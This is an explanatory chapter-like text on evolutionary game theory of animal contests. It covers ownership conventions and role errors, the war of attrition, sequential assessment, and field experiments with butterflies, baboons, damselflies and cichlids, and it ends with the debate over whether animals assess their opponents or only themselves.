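The ownership convention fails to prevent a fight when both contestants believe they are the owner. This can happen when an owner leaves to feed and a newcomer settles in before it returns, or when an intruder finds a site unattended and takes it to be vacant. Each contestant then escalates, as the convention requires of an owner. If both believe they are the intruder, they only display, and neither is hurt.

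### How many mistakes a convention can survive

Suppose each contestant misreads its role with probability e, independently of its opponent. Both act as owner when the real owner is right and the intruder is wrong, which happens in a fraction e(1 − e) of contests. With V = 4 and C = 10, the results are as follows.

| Chance of misreading one's role | Contests that end in a fight | Average payoff |
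|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 5% | 4.75% | 1.76 |
| 10% | 9% | 1.55 |
| 20% | 16% | 1.20 |
| 25% | 18.75% | 1.06 |
| No convention | 16% | 1.20 |

At an error rate of 5%, the convention still prevents more than two-thirds of the fights that would occur without it, but at 20% it prevents none.

The convention is still stable beyond that point. A contestant that believes it is the owner will meet resistance if exactly one of the two has mistaken its role, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Escalating is the better choice while this probability is below V/C, or 40%, which is the case until e reaches about 27.6%. A contestant that believes it is the intruder always does better to give way, since at least half of its opponents will fight.

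At error rates between 20% and 27.6%, the convention is stable but leaves everyone worse off than having no convention would. At 25%, contestants that follow it average 1.06, whereas they would average 1.2 if they all ignored roles and escalated 40% of the time. But a lone contestant that did this would average 0.8, so none gains by switching first.

Dangerous weapons make accuracy more important. If C rises to 40, contestants without a convention become so cautious that they fight in only 1% of contests. Followers of the convention don't become more cautious, because a contestant that believes it is the owner always escalates. Once they misread their roles slightly more than 1% of the time, they fight more often than contestants without a convention. The convention still remains stable up to an error rate of about 5.3%. At 5%, followers average a payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.8 for contestants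 without a convention.

These figures depend on the mistakes being independent. If the same event misleads both contestants, so that the owner thinks it is the intruder and the intruder thinks it is the owner, they swap roles and settle the dispute peacefully. The convention works only if the two sides agree about who the owner is, even if they are both wrong.

### Mistaking who is larger

In 1976, Maynard Smith and Parker modelled the effect of mistakes, using size rather than ownership as the cue. Half the population is large and half is small, and in the main case a large animal always beats a small one. A contestant doesn't know its own size but judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or equal. It is right two-thirds of the time, and it never mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one or the reverse.

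The stable strategy is to attack an opponent that seems smaller and give way to one that seems larger, as long as C is between about 0.2 and 18 times V. The response to an apparent equal depends on the danger. Contestants always escalate if C is less than V, and never do if C is more than 8/3 of V. In between, they escalate with probability

(8 − 3a)/(5a)

where a is C/V. With V = 4 and C = 10, this is 4%. Contestants that could judge size perfectly would escalate against an equal 40% of the time. The rough judges are more cautious because an apparent equal may really be larger, and a larger opponent will probably attack and is certain to win.

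Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that escalation will be more frequent when contestants cannot judge the cue reliably. Their own equations show that this depends on the payoffs:

| Contests that end in a fight | C = 10 | C = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement of relative size | 8% | 0.5% |
| Judgement right two-thirds of the time | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| No judgement of size | 16% | 1% |

When C is 10, rough judgement leads to fewer fights than perfect judgement, because it makes contestants wary of apparent equals. When C is 40, rough judgement leads to more fights than having no cue. All of those fights are between animals of the same size, each of which thinks the other is smaller.

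Maynard Smith and Parker also considered a case in which the larger animal wins only two-thirds of its fights. The common-sense strategy is stable over a similar range, but a paradoxical rule that the apparently larger animal gives way is also stable once C is somewhat more than twice V.

### Mistakes in a waiting contest

In a war of attrition, a mistaken owner keeps accumulating losses until one side quits, rather than risking a sudden injury. In *The asymmetric war of attrition* (1981, published as a journal article in 1982), Hammerstein and Parker analysed waiting contests in which the two sides differ in what they stand to gain or how fast their losses grow, and can mistake their roles.

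Their problem can be worked through with a territory worth 5 to its owner and 3 to an intruder, and an error rate of 5%. In the stable outcome, contestants that believe they are intruders leave at random times before the cost reaches

s = −4 ln(1 − 2e(1 − e))

which here is 0.4. They have a reason to wait briefly, because the opponent may also believe that it is the intruder and be about to leave. An opponent that is still there when the cost reaches 0.4 must believe that it is the owner, so waiting any longer is a mistake for an intruder.

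If both contestants think they are the owner, they continue as if there were no roles, and each loses about 2.4 on average. Such contests are rare enough that the average loss over all contests is only about 0.3 per contestant. In a waiting contest without roles, each side loses 2.

In this game, mistakes also eliminate the paradoxical convention, under which intruders win. Occasionally both contestants believe they are the intruder, and both wait. Either could be the real owner, so the territory is worth 4 to each on average, and selection adjusts their persistence to that value. A real owner, which values the territory at 5, then benefits from refusing to leave, as it would in a population that ignores roles, and the convention breaks down. Under the ownership convention, an intruder would lose by refusing to leave, because it values the territory at only 3.

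In this way, mistakes lead to Parker and Rubenstein's result that only the common-sense rule survives once the reserve strategy comes into use. In the hawk-dove game, both conventions remain stable when error rates are small, because a contestant cannot test its opponent without risking injury. In *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Grodwohl and Parker (2023) record that Parker is still ambivalent about arbitrary roles. As a naturalist, he doubts that they settle contests, and he thinks they cannot do so in a war of attrition if individuals assess payoffs accurately. As a theoretician, he accepts the proof for the hawk-dove game.

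The rare animal that never gives up, which left Nalebuff and Riley with a single equilibrium, can have a similar effect. *Instant exit from the asymmetric war of attrition* works out that equilibrium for two players who each know only their own valuation of the prize, but who both know that one of them comes from a group that tends to value it more. The player from the other group almost always leaves at once, even if it happens to value the prize more. A rare mistake can therefore shorten waiting contests by removing doubt about which side should leave.

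### Mistakes that only intruders make

An intruder that finds a site while the owner is away may well believe it owns the site, whereas the owner has less reason to think it is an intruder. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, asked whether this difference could help explain why "owner wins" is common and "intruder wins" is so rare. In their model, an intruder believes it is the owner with probability θ. They found that this confusion can widen the range of conditions under which the ownership convention is stable in a single hawk-dove contest.

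The hawk-dove payoffs used so far show how such mistakes can undermine the rival convention. Under the paradoxical convention, an intruder that thinks it is the owner does not attack, so its mistake causes no fight. But consider a mutant that escalates whenever it believes it is the owner. In every contest where the intruder has made this mistake, the mutant gets the whole prize instead of half, whichever side it is on. In return it must fight whenever it really is the owner and the intruder knows its own role. The paradoxical convention is stable only if

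θ < (C − V)/(C + V)

while the ownership convention is stable if C > V and

θ < V/(2C − V)

When the prize is worth V = 9 and losing a fight costs C = 10, the paradoxical convention fails once about 5% of intruders are mistaken, but the ownership convention holds with up to 82% mistaken. With V = 4 and C = 10, the paradoxical convention is more robust, with a limit of 43% compared with 25% for the ownership convention. In this simple version, intruders' mistakes favour owners only when the prize is worth more than half the cost of losing a fight.

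Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues also built a more realistic model, in which animals without a site search for one and find it with a fixed probability in each period. If an animal fights the owner and loses, it is injured and can no longer search. The winner may be injured too, and an injured owner surrenders its site to the next attacker. An animal gets the full payoff if it ends with a site and no injury, less if it ends as an injured owner, and nothing if it has no site.

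In earlier models of this kind, owners won by convention only if they were intrinsically more likely to win fights. Mistakes by intruders made it easier for the ownership convention to evolve without that advantage. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues still concluded that confusion over ownership does not seem to fully explain why "intruder wins" is so rare.

### Experiments that created two owners

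The theory predicts that two contestants that each believe they are the owner will fight much harder than an owner and an intruder would. Researchers have tested this by giving two animals a claim to the same place.

Nick Davies tried to make two male speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods both act as the owner of the same sunspot by releasing the second without the first noticing. Usually the owner saw the other male at once and chased it away. Davies told Sridhar that, as he remembered it, he succeeded in only five cases. When the two males eventually met, they had "an extraordinarily escalated fight", whereas ordinary contests ended within seconds. He compared them to two drivers arguing over a parking space. To his later embarrassment, he was so thrilled by the fights that he let the butterflies fly out of view and did not record which male came back.

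Maynard Smith and Parker had already described a similar experiment by Gilbert on the swallowtail *Papilio zelicaon*. Males of this species occupy hilltops in California, where unmated females come to find them. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the days between. After two weeks he released both on the same day. An intruder normally retreats from an occupied hilltop without a prolonged contest, but these two had a long, physically damaging fight before one withdrew.

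Hans Kummer compared disputed and undisputed ownership in hamadryas baboons, whose males keep lasting possession of one or more females. When Kummer removed a male from a wild troop, other males took over his females, and the males settled ownership by fighting when he returned. In an enclosure, Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes and then let in a second male that had been watching. The second male avoided conflict. When Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with another female, the first to arrive again kept her.

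Because the same two males took each role in turn, a difference in strength cannot explain why the first arrival won both times. Maynard Smith and Parker considered this a clear case of an almost uncorrelated asymmetry. They acknowledged that the female might be worth slightly more to the first male, which had already put effort into bonding with her.

The baboons and butterflies also seem to differ in how long a claim lasts. A baboon removed from his troop fought for his females when he returned, as if he still owned them, whereas the butterflies that Davies removed lost their sunspots to newcomers within minutes. If both species follow an ownership convention, an absence that would cause a fight between two baboons would only swap the roles of owner and intruder between two butterflies.

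In 1988 Jonathan Waage linked escalated territorial disputes in the damselfly *Calopteryx maculata* to confusion over which male was the resident. In *Escalated damselfly territorial contests are energetic wars of attrition* (1990), Marden and Waage used such confusion to find out what decides a fight when neither male has the advantage of being the only resident. They manipulated 13 pairs of neighbouring males so that both males in each pair became residents of the same territory, which led to prolonged, escalated contests. Winning was more often correlated with how much fat a male had left at the end than with his size or any physical feature related to flight.

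Marden and Waage found the same pattern in 11 natural contests in which a persistent intruder displaced the resident. Fat reserves were lowest in immature and old males, and highest in young males that had just begun to appear at the water. Males rarely feed while holding a territory, so a long fight uses energy they cannot easily replace. Worthen and Harrell report that younger mature males with larger fat reserves are generally more likely to gain and keep territories, while older males that have lost theirs still have some reproductive success.

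These results fit a war of attrition in which the male with more energy can persist longer. Marden and Waage measured fat after the contests, so part of the difference could have arisen during the fight if the losers used more energy. But both males fly for the same length of time, so a difference in reserves before the contest is the simpler explanation.

### A mistaken role or a valued place

The ownership convention predicts a long fight between two owners, but so do the other explanations for why residents win. Two males that have held the same territory may both have learned that it is valuable. If animals treat ownership as a sign of strength, two owners will each expect to win. Even Takeuchi's theory of mistaken courtship predicts a long chase, because both males have reason to think the place is safe.

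How long each animal had to learn about the site helps to show whether the contestants fought because both thought they were the owner or because both had come to value the site more. Gilbert's swallowtails had each spent about a week on the hilltop, so both had plenty of time to learn its value. The neighbouring damselflies already had experience of holding territories. Davies's experiment is better evidence for an effect of role, because there is little to learn about a moving sunspot, but it rests on only about five cases.

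In the later cage experiment, male speckled woods fought harder for a sunspot after meeting females, which suggests that the sunspot's value to them affects how hard they fight. But the males that gave up quickly had already lost to the same opponent, which may have made them more willing to leave.

The 11 natural damselfly contests show that prolonged fights can also occur when no experimenter has created two owners. Marden and Waage suggested that large fat reserves allow some intruders to overcome the resident's usual advantage. Such an intruder may recognize that another male owns the territory and fight because it can outlast him. A prolonged fight alone therefore does not show that either side has mistaken its role.

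A more decisive experiment would use males that had never fought each other and vary how long both had held the same site before they met. If perceived role causes the escalation, two males should fight at full intensity after a few minutes of possession, and more time should make no difference. If value causes it, fights should be longer when both males have held the site for longer.

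## How contestants can measure each other during a contest

Two animals that both believe they own a site cannot settle the dispute by role, but one of them is usually stronger. If both can find out which one before either is seriously injured, the weaker has a good reason to leave. Parker made this argument in 1974, in the same issue of the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* as Maynard Smith's analysis of roles. Grodwohl and Parker recount that Parker already had a draft when he read Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 article on contests between equals. But the male dung flies he had watched fighting over females were plainly unequal. Parker called fighting ability "resource-holding power" because he was thinking of a male keeping hold of a female, and the term later became "resource-holding potential".

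Suppose the stronger animal would win 80% of escalated fights, with V = 4 and C = 10 as before. The weaker animal would lose 7.2 on average by fighting (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 10), while the stronger would gain 1.2. If each loses 0.5 in a pushing match that shows both which is stronger, the weaker does far better to walk away. Parker therefore proposed that selection shapes harmless pushing and display into tests of who would win a dangerous fight. He expected some contests to turn dangerous anyway, because a harmless test may not reveal a clear advantage when the opponents are very similar.

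The evolution of weapons fits this argument. Leimar and McNamara cite Emlen's finding that weapons tend to begin as small, dangerous structures, such as short, sharp horns. Later versions are often larger and more complex, and rivals use them to judge each other's status. The stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps have not changed in this way. Contests in these species are dangerous, and the weapons have evolved to damage or kill.

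### A contest in rounds

In his 1974 article, Parker did not specify how animals assess each other. Two years later, Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a simple mechanism in which two rams butt heads in a series of rounds. The stronger ram wins each round with probability x, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Both rams know x, but neither knows at the start which is stronger. The prize is worth 10. The loser of the first round suffers a loss of 1, and the losers of the next four rounds suffer losses of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

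After losing a round, a ram can retreat or continue. Its strategy specifies the earliest round in which a loss will make it retreat. For simplicity, Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that a ram considers only the result of the latest round. The stable strategies imply these combined losses for the two rams.

| Chance that the stronger ram wins a round | Stable strategy | Combined losses per contest |
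|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% retreat on losing round 1, and 72% not before round 4 | 9.4 |
| 70–80% | Retreat on losing round 3 | 7 |
| 85–90% | Retreat on losing round 2 | 3 |
| 95–100% | Retreat on losing round 1 | 1 |

The rams lose almost as much as the prize is worth when rounds give no information about strength, and a tenth of the prize's value when each round is a nearly perfect guide to it. When each round is 65% accurate, the stable outcome is still a mixture, with more than half of the rams holding out until round 4.

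A ram that has just lost a round has a chance of 2x(1 − x) of winning the next one. If x = 0.7, that chance is 42%. Suppose its opponent will leave if it loses the next round. After losing round 2, a ram that continues for one more round can expect 0.42 × 10 − 0.58 × 4, a gain of about 1.9. After losing round 3, it can expect 0.42 × 10 − 0.58 × 8, a loss of about 0.4, so it should retreat. If x = 0.9, the chance of winning the next round is only 18%, and the ram should retreat after losing round 2.

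Ignoring earlier rounds wastes information. When x = 0.7, the rams fight three rounds but only the last decides the contest, so the weaker ram wins 30% of the time. If the contest went to whichever ram won at least two of the three rounds, the weaker ram would win only 22% of the time.

### Sampling an opponent's strength

Magnus Enquist, a student of animal behaviour in Stockholm, thought that the hawk-dove game did not capture how animals fight. According to Grodwohl and Parker, he asked Olof Leimar, then a doctoral student in theoretical physics, for help with the mathematics. In their sequential assessment game, published in 1983, contestants can use everything they have observed since the contest began.

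Oxford University Press' *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, a textbook supplement, describes the game in detail. Contestants A and B lose fitness at different rates while they fight, and the one that loses it more slowly is the better fighter. A's relative fighting ability, θ, is positive if B loses fitness faster, negative if A does, and zero if they are equal. For B the value is the same with the opposite sign. Neither knows θ at the start, so at each step a contestant does the following:

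1. It takes a sample of its relative fighting ability, which equals the true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. It averages this sample with all its earlier ones.
3. It compares the average with the quitting threshold for that step.
4. It leaves if the average is below the threshold, and otherwise takes another sample.

After n samples, the average typically differs from the true value by about σ/√n, its standard error. The threshold starts far below zero because one bad sample may be mostly error, and it rises towards zero as the average becomes more reliable.

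The threshold is the average at which leaving and staying have the same expected payoff. A contestant that leaves gains nothing and has no further losses. One that stays loses something in at least one more step, and gains only if its opponent eventually leaves. The opponent's readiness to leave depends on its own threshold, so we have to calculate the two thresholds together. The solution is a series of thresholds, one for each step, that is the best response to an opponent using the same series.

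Simulated evolution can also produce a threshold for giving up. In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011) simulated 1,000 groups of ten animals for 5,000 generations. Each animal adds up the evidence that it is weaker and gives up when the total exceeds an inherited limit, T. The limit starts at zero and changes by mutation, and animals that do better in contests leave more offspring. Because T limits the total, the average at which an animal gives up rises toward zero as it takes more samples. With T = 3, an animal leaves if its average is below −3 after one sample, −0.75 after four, or −0.19 after 16.

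### Why close matches last longest

The time needed to judge an opponent depends on how large the difference between the contestants is compared with the errors in measuring it. Suppose σ = 1 and the true difference, θ, is 0.5. If θ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates of loss, the weaker contestant loses fitness about 1.65 times as fast as the stronger. The table shows how often the average has the wrong sign, which makes the weaker contestant seem stronger than its opponent.

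| Number of samples | True difference of 0.5 | True difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 4 | 16% | 42% |
| 16 | 2% | 34% |
| 400 | Almost never | 2% |

A difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many samples to judge with the same accuracy. Between well-matched opponents, both averages stay near zero, so neither contestant quickly gathers enough evidence to leave. With the limit T = 3, and ignoring random error, the weaker animal would leave after about six samples if the difference were 0.5 and after about 30 if it were 0.1.

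Contestants do not normally wait until they are nearly certain which of them is stronger, because each sample takes time and energy or risks injury. Errors in assessment therefore decide many close contests. These contests vary widely in length, and the slightly weaker side sometimes wins. Larger errors make contests longer on average.

The stakes affect how long a contest lasts. When fighting is more costly, the threshold moves closer to zero and contestants leave on weaker evidence. When the prize is more valuable, the threshold moves down and they stay longer. In simulations by Franz and colleagues, more valuable prizes led to longer fights, which the stronger animal was more likely to win. Shorter contests are therefore less costly but also less accurate. Parker and Rubenstein had reached similar conclusions in 1981 for contests in which information has a cost. They found that selection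 favours short contests when costs are high relative to the prize, each round is informative and the opponents differ greatly.

Contestants in the symmetric war of attrition learn nothing about relative strength by waiting. In an assessment contest, they learn about it by testing each other, but testing an opponent can also give information away. A weak animal that enters a pushing match may learn that its rival is strong, but it also reveals its own weakness. *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap, 2014) includes this problem in a hawk-dove game where contestants choose how much effort to put into assessment. In the sequential assessment game, contestants can sample an opponent only by fighting it.

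### Value, ownership and danger

In later versions of the game, contestants can differ in how much they value the prize as well as in strength. An animal that values the prize more than its opponent does has a lower threshold, so it may outlast a slightly stronger opponent.

An intruder should start with a low estimate of its chances if most owners are strong. This expectation works like samples taken before the contest. Suppose it carries as much weight as four samples with an average of −0.5. If the intruder then takes four real samples that average +0.3, its overall estimate is still −0.1, so it may leave even though the contest has gone well.

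The game can also include fatal fights. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over the webs of females, which are valuable because they are hard to find. Leimar and McNamara report that researchers successfully fitted a version of the game to data from these contests, and that it predicted whether a contest would end with a lethal injury or with one male giving up. Contestants can therefore assess each other even in very dangerous fights, but a male with few other chances to mate needs strong evidence before it leaves.

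### From display to wrestling

The original game allows several behaviours only if they all provide the same kind and amount of information. Real contestants often switch from one behaviour to another. Red deer stags, for example, may roar at each other, then walk side by side, and finally lock antlers. In 1990 Enquist and colleagues extended the game to behaviours that differ in cost and in how much information they provide.

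Repeating one behaviour becomes less useful with time. If σ = 1, the standard error falls from 1 after one sample to 0.5 after four, but another four samples reduce it only to 0.35. A display may also reveal only one part of fighting ability, however often an animal repeats it. At some point, a more costly behaviour that provides better information becomes worthwhile. Oxford University Press lists four predictions from this version of the game:

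- A contest has distinct phases, and within each phase the contestants use one or more behaviours at a constant rate and intensity.
- The cheapest informative behaviours come first, and more costly and revealing ones follow.
- The division into phases does not depend on how different the contestants are.
- Very unequal opponents stop in an early phase, while well-matched ones may go through every phase and end with a dangerous fight.

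Opponents that turn out to be very unequal should therefore follow the same course as well-matched ones until one of them leaves. If opponents of similar size attacked at once while others only displayed, their behaviour would not fit the model.

Enquist and colleagues compared the model with contests between males of *Nannacara anomala*, a dwarf cichlid fish. Two males first display their sides to each other, then beat their tails, which pushes water at the opponent, and finally grip each other by the mouth and wrestle. In fish, a side display gives partial information about size. Tail beating gives a better estimate but is riskier, and mouth wrestling gives even better information.

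In an earlier experiment, reported in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, Enquist and Jakobsson (1986) paired fish that differed markedly in weight. The smaller the difference, the longer they fought and the more likely they were to go from tail beating to mouth wrestling. Weight difference also predicted the winner very well.

The 1990 comparison found qualitative agreement with the model. Less demanding and less informative behaviour came early, while more demanding and more informative behaviour came later, in longer contests between fish of similar fighting ability. The order of the phases does not show what the fish learn in each. A student thesis, *Assessment of Swimming Performance, Body Size and Aggression in a Dwarf Cichlid*, aimed to show that each phase tests a different component of fighting ability: aggressiveness, body size or swimming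 performance. If so, the fish change behaviour to measure something new, rather than to measure the same thing more accurately.

Contests in another cichlid test more directly whether the phases depend on the size difference. *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* reports staged contests in which the larger fish weighed 1.02 to 4.86 times as much as the smaller. The fish displayed their sides, bit, wrestled with their mouths and circled, in a consistent order. Contests were shorter when the weight ratio was larger. But as the model predicts, when a pair went on to another phase, the length of the phase before it did not depend on the ratio.

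This result is stronger evidence for the model than contest length is, because close matches can also last longer when each animal fights until its own endurance runs out. But the model does not fit all animals equally well. Leimar and McNamara note that contests in some species have no clear phases, and that theorists have not fully explained when and why phases occur.

### How a ranking stores the result

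The sequential assessment game treats every contest as a first meeting. Animals that live in groups meet the same rivals repeatedly, so one assessment can prevent many later fights if both contestants remember it.

Franz and colleagues added this kind of memory to their simulation. Before each conflict, both animals decide whether they are willing to fight, and they fight only if both are. The outcome changes each animal's willingness to fight that opponent again, and the direction of the change evolves. If winning makes an animal more willing and losing makes it less willing, the pair soon has a stable dominant and subordinate, and the dominant then takes the prize each time without a fight.

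The opposite rule also evolved, but only for prizes of low value. Winners became less willing to fight and losers more willing, so they took turns. When the two strategies competed directly, animals that formed rankings did better on average because they persisted longer in fights, but turn-takers did better among themselves because they fought rarely and briefly. Each strategy could therefore resist the other once it was common. For valuable prizes, only rankings evolved, and a pair often fought several times before one animal gave way for good.

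Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, examined when a ranking is the stable outcome. Two animals repeatedly play the hawk-dove game for a prize worth 1. If neither escalates, they share it. If they fight, the winner incurs a penalty of 0.1 and the loser a larger one, which varies between simulations. When both animals knew their chances of winning from the start, a single strategy was evolutionarily stable at all three loser penalties tested.

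| Cost of losing a fight | Weaker animal's chance of winning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Below 18% | The weaker gives way |
| 0.2 | 18–36% | They fight every time after the first meeting |
| 0.2 | 36–50% | They share |
| 0.6 | Below 40% | The weaker gives way |
| 0.6 | 40–50% | They share |
| 1.2 | Any | The weaker gives way |

Sharing is stable only between animals of similar strength, and only if losing a fight is not too harmful. Under most other conditions, the weaker animal gives way.

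Animals seldom know their exact chances of winning in advance, so Hall and colleagues also simulated animals that treat each fight as one sample and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An animal that begins with no opinion and has won m fights and lost n estimates this chance as (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). The most successful strategies fought for a limited time and then settled into a stable relationship without fights.

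In many of these strategies, the animal began with some optimism. It might behave as if it had already won four fights, so that an unlucky defeat does not make it give up too soon. When the penalty for losing is 1.2, an animal that relies on its average estimate keeps fighting until it believes its chance of winning is below 50%. An animal with no initial opinion therefore gives way after losing its first fight, while one that starts with four imagined wins gives way only when its losses exceed its wins by five.

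| Stronger animal's chance of winning a fight | Initial outlook | Average number of fights | Pairs in which the weaker becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No opinion | 1 | 30% |
| 70% | Optimistic | 12 | 1% |
| 55% | No opinion | 1 | 45% |
| 55% | Optimistic | 23 | 27% |

As in a single contest, a close match takes longer to judge and more often ends with the wrong winner. Optimism improves accuracy but leads to more fights. The most optimistic animals did less well when defeats were harmful.

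Learning by fighting is not always worthwhile. An animal using the strategy known as Grim shares the prize until its opponent escalates, then escalates in every later meeting. A learner, which starts a fight to find out which animal is stronger, therefore faces an aggressive opponent from then on. Even a strong learner will probably end up with less than it would have had by sharing. As a result, learners cannot spread in a population of Grim animals, although peaceful animals can increase in number by chance.

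A ranking can also stay wrong. In this model animals learn only by fighting, so once one gives way, neither learns anything new. If the stronger animal gave way after a few unlucky defeats, it will keep doing so. Hall and colleagues assume that strength never changes, but if a subordinate did grow stronger than the animal above it, neither would discover this until the subordinate fought again.

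## Do animals really compare themselves with their opponents?

In most fights, the weaker animal leaves first. It may have discovered that it is weaker, as in the sequential assessment game, or it may have reached the limit of the losses it can bear. The same animal wins in both cases, so biologists cannot tell from the outcome what the loser knew. Parker recalls that the earliest contest models assumed mutual assessment, in which each contestant judges both itself and its opponent. For years, most biologists thought the evidence supported that assumption.

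### Fighting to a limit

Under self-assessment, an animal decides when to quit from its own condition and the costs it has already borne. Theorists have developed three main models of this.

In the war of attrition without assessment, which Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Dugatkin published in 1996, each animal can give only a certain amount of time to a contest, and stronger animals can give more. The energetic war of attrition, which Payne and Pagel published the same year, replaces time with energy, so animals can differ in both how much they can use and how fast they use it. In both models, an animal stays up to its own limit without taking account of its opponent. For example, an animal that can use 12 units of energy and uses 1 a minute can stay for 12 minutes, while another with the same reserves that uses 1.5 a minute leaves after 8.

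In Payne's 1998 cumulative assessment model, an animal's losses also include harm from its opponent. For example, an animal might give up after losing 12 units, and lose 1 unit a minute through its own effort. If a rival's blows take another 1 unit a minute, the animal gives up after 6 minutes. If a stronger rival's blows take 2 units a minute, it gives up after 4. It leaves sooner against the stronger rival because its losses mount faster, and it need not know anything about the rival.

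A weaker animal could avoid what seems a wasteful fight to its limit by leaving early, but only if it has information about its opponent. *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests* (Briffa and Elwood, 2009) suggests that some kinds of animal may lack the mental ability to gather and use this information.

The models differ in what they predict about the length of a contest.

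| Model | What makes the loser leave | If the loser is stronger | If the winner is stronger | If an evenly matched pair is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War of attrition without assessment | Its time limit | Longer | No direct effect | Longer |
| Energetic war of attrition | Its energy limit | Longer | No direct effect | Longer |
| Cumulative assessment | Its limit, reached sooner because of harm from the opponent | Longer | Shorter | Longer |
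| Sequential assessment | Evidence that it is weaker | Longer | Shorter | No change |

In the two wars of attrition, the contest ends when the loser reaches its limit, so the winner's strength has no direct effect on how long it lasts. Briffa and Elwood still expect contests with strong winners to last longer, because a strong winner may have beaten a fairly strong loser, while a weak winner can only have beaten an even weaker one.

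### The flaw in the old test

Biologists used to test the sequential assessment game by checking whether contests were shorter when the two animals differed more in size, and they found this pattern in nearly every species. Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood explain the problem with this test in *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* (Scientific American, 2019).

In 1990 Elwood's group studied amphipods, small shrimplike animals whose males try to pull females out of each other's grasp. Heavier losers held out longer, but the winner's weight made no difference. Males of the spider *Metellina mengei* seemed to compare themselves by stretching out their long front legs side by side, but the winner's size didn't affect how long the contest lasted either. Most biologists dismissed the amphipod result as an oddity. Then Phil Taylor found the same pattern in a jumping spider and contacted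 Elwood.

Taylor and Elwood (2003), in *The mismeasure of animal contests*, showed that the usual test, which checks whether more unequal pairs have shorter contests, could not distinguish mutual assessment from self-assessment. In their simulations, more unequal pairs had shorter contests even though the animals learned nothing about their opponents.

To see why, suppose that strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that animals meet at random, and that each can fight for ten minutes multiplied by its strength. If two opponents differ by 0.8, the weaker one must have a strength below 0.2. It averages 0.1, so the contest lasts 1 minute on average. If they differ by only 0.1, the weaker one averages 0.45 and the contest lasts 4.5 minutes on average. The table gives the correlations in this population, and those we would see if animals compared themselves and contests became steadily shorter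 as the difference grew.

| Correlation of contest length with | Each fights to its own limit | Each compares itself with its opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in strength | −0.5 | −1 |
| Loser's strength | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winner's strength | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Fights tend to be shorter when opponents differ more in strength, whether animals compare themselves with their opponents or judge only their own strength, so this pattern does not show that they compare. The long fights between well-matched dwarf cichlids, for example, could occur under either rule. Taylor and Elwood recommended measuring the effects of the loser's and the winner's strength separately. When researchers did this with old data on stalk-eyed flies, only the loser's size was related to how long fights lasted, although biologists had thought the flies compared the length of their eye stalks.

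The new test can rule out mutual assessment but cannot prove it, because cumulative assessment also makes contests shorter when the winner is stronger. Briffa and Elwood list shore crabs, house crickets, jumping spiders and killifish as showing this pattern, and doubt that any of them relies on mutual assessment alone.

Researchers can match opponents for size and see whether large pairs fight for longer than small ones, as they should if each animal fights until it reaches its own limit. They can also watch how a fight develops. Under cumulative assessment, a fight can intensify or ease off within a phase, which the sequential assessment game rules out. Fallow deer bucks clash head-on less often as a fight goes on, which fits self-assessment but not the sequential assessment game.

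### Evidence from many species

*All by myself?* (Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto, 2019) is a meta-analysis of published results, with a database of 174 correlations from 36 species. When researchers paired opponents at random, contests lasted longer if the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect. The pattern was similar whether or not the animals touched each other when they fought. When opponents were evenly matched, stronger pairs fought for longer.

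The result for matched pairs is the better evidence that animals fight to their own limits. If they judged only relative strength, two strong animals would take no longer to settle a dispute than two weak ones. Pinto and colleagues concluded that most species follow the rules of the simple or energetic war of attrition, but they also found that, in most species, behaviour during contests did not fit those models' assumptions. For example, unequal opponents were less likely to escalate, as the sequential assessment game predicts. Self-assessment might explain this too, if the weaker animal tends to reach its limit before the fight becomes dangerous.

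In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) asked whether the harm animals suffer in fights explains why species differ in their assessment strategies. An animal that always fights to its limit suffers that harm every time it loses. Over a lifetime, the harm could be severe if its opponents have claws or horns, so Massote and colleagues expected mutual assessment in species that fight with weapons and self-assessment in the others.

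The analysis covered 80 correlations between contest length and strength, 40 for losers and 40 for winners, from 36 species. It classed contests as costly in the 22 species that use weapons in physical fights, and as low-cost in the other 14. The relationship between strength and contest length depended on the cost of fighting and whether the animal had won or lost (test statistic 19.41, three degrees of freedom).

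| | Species that fight with weapons | Other species |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation for losers | Positive | Not clearly different from zero |
| Average correlation for winners | Not clearly different from zero | Not clearly different from zero |
| Species whose fights escalate from phase to phase | 90.9% | 71.4% |

The results for the armed species looked like self-assessment, although Massote and colleagues had expected a negative correlation for winners in these species. Among the unarmed species, five seemed to use self-assessment, five mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

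Massote and colleagues' preferred explanation is that weapons evolve where losing is disastrous, which resembles Grafen's argument about animals with nothing to lose. In some fig wasps, males that lose rarely reproduce, whereas a male damselfly that loses a mating site can find another or try to mate in some other way. Massote and colleagues also suggest that animals may be unable to judge an opponent while grappling with it, or that those with larger weapons may also withstand blows better. Nobody has yet compared the lifetime reproductive success of winners and losers across species that assess in different ways, so their preferred explanation remains untested.

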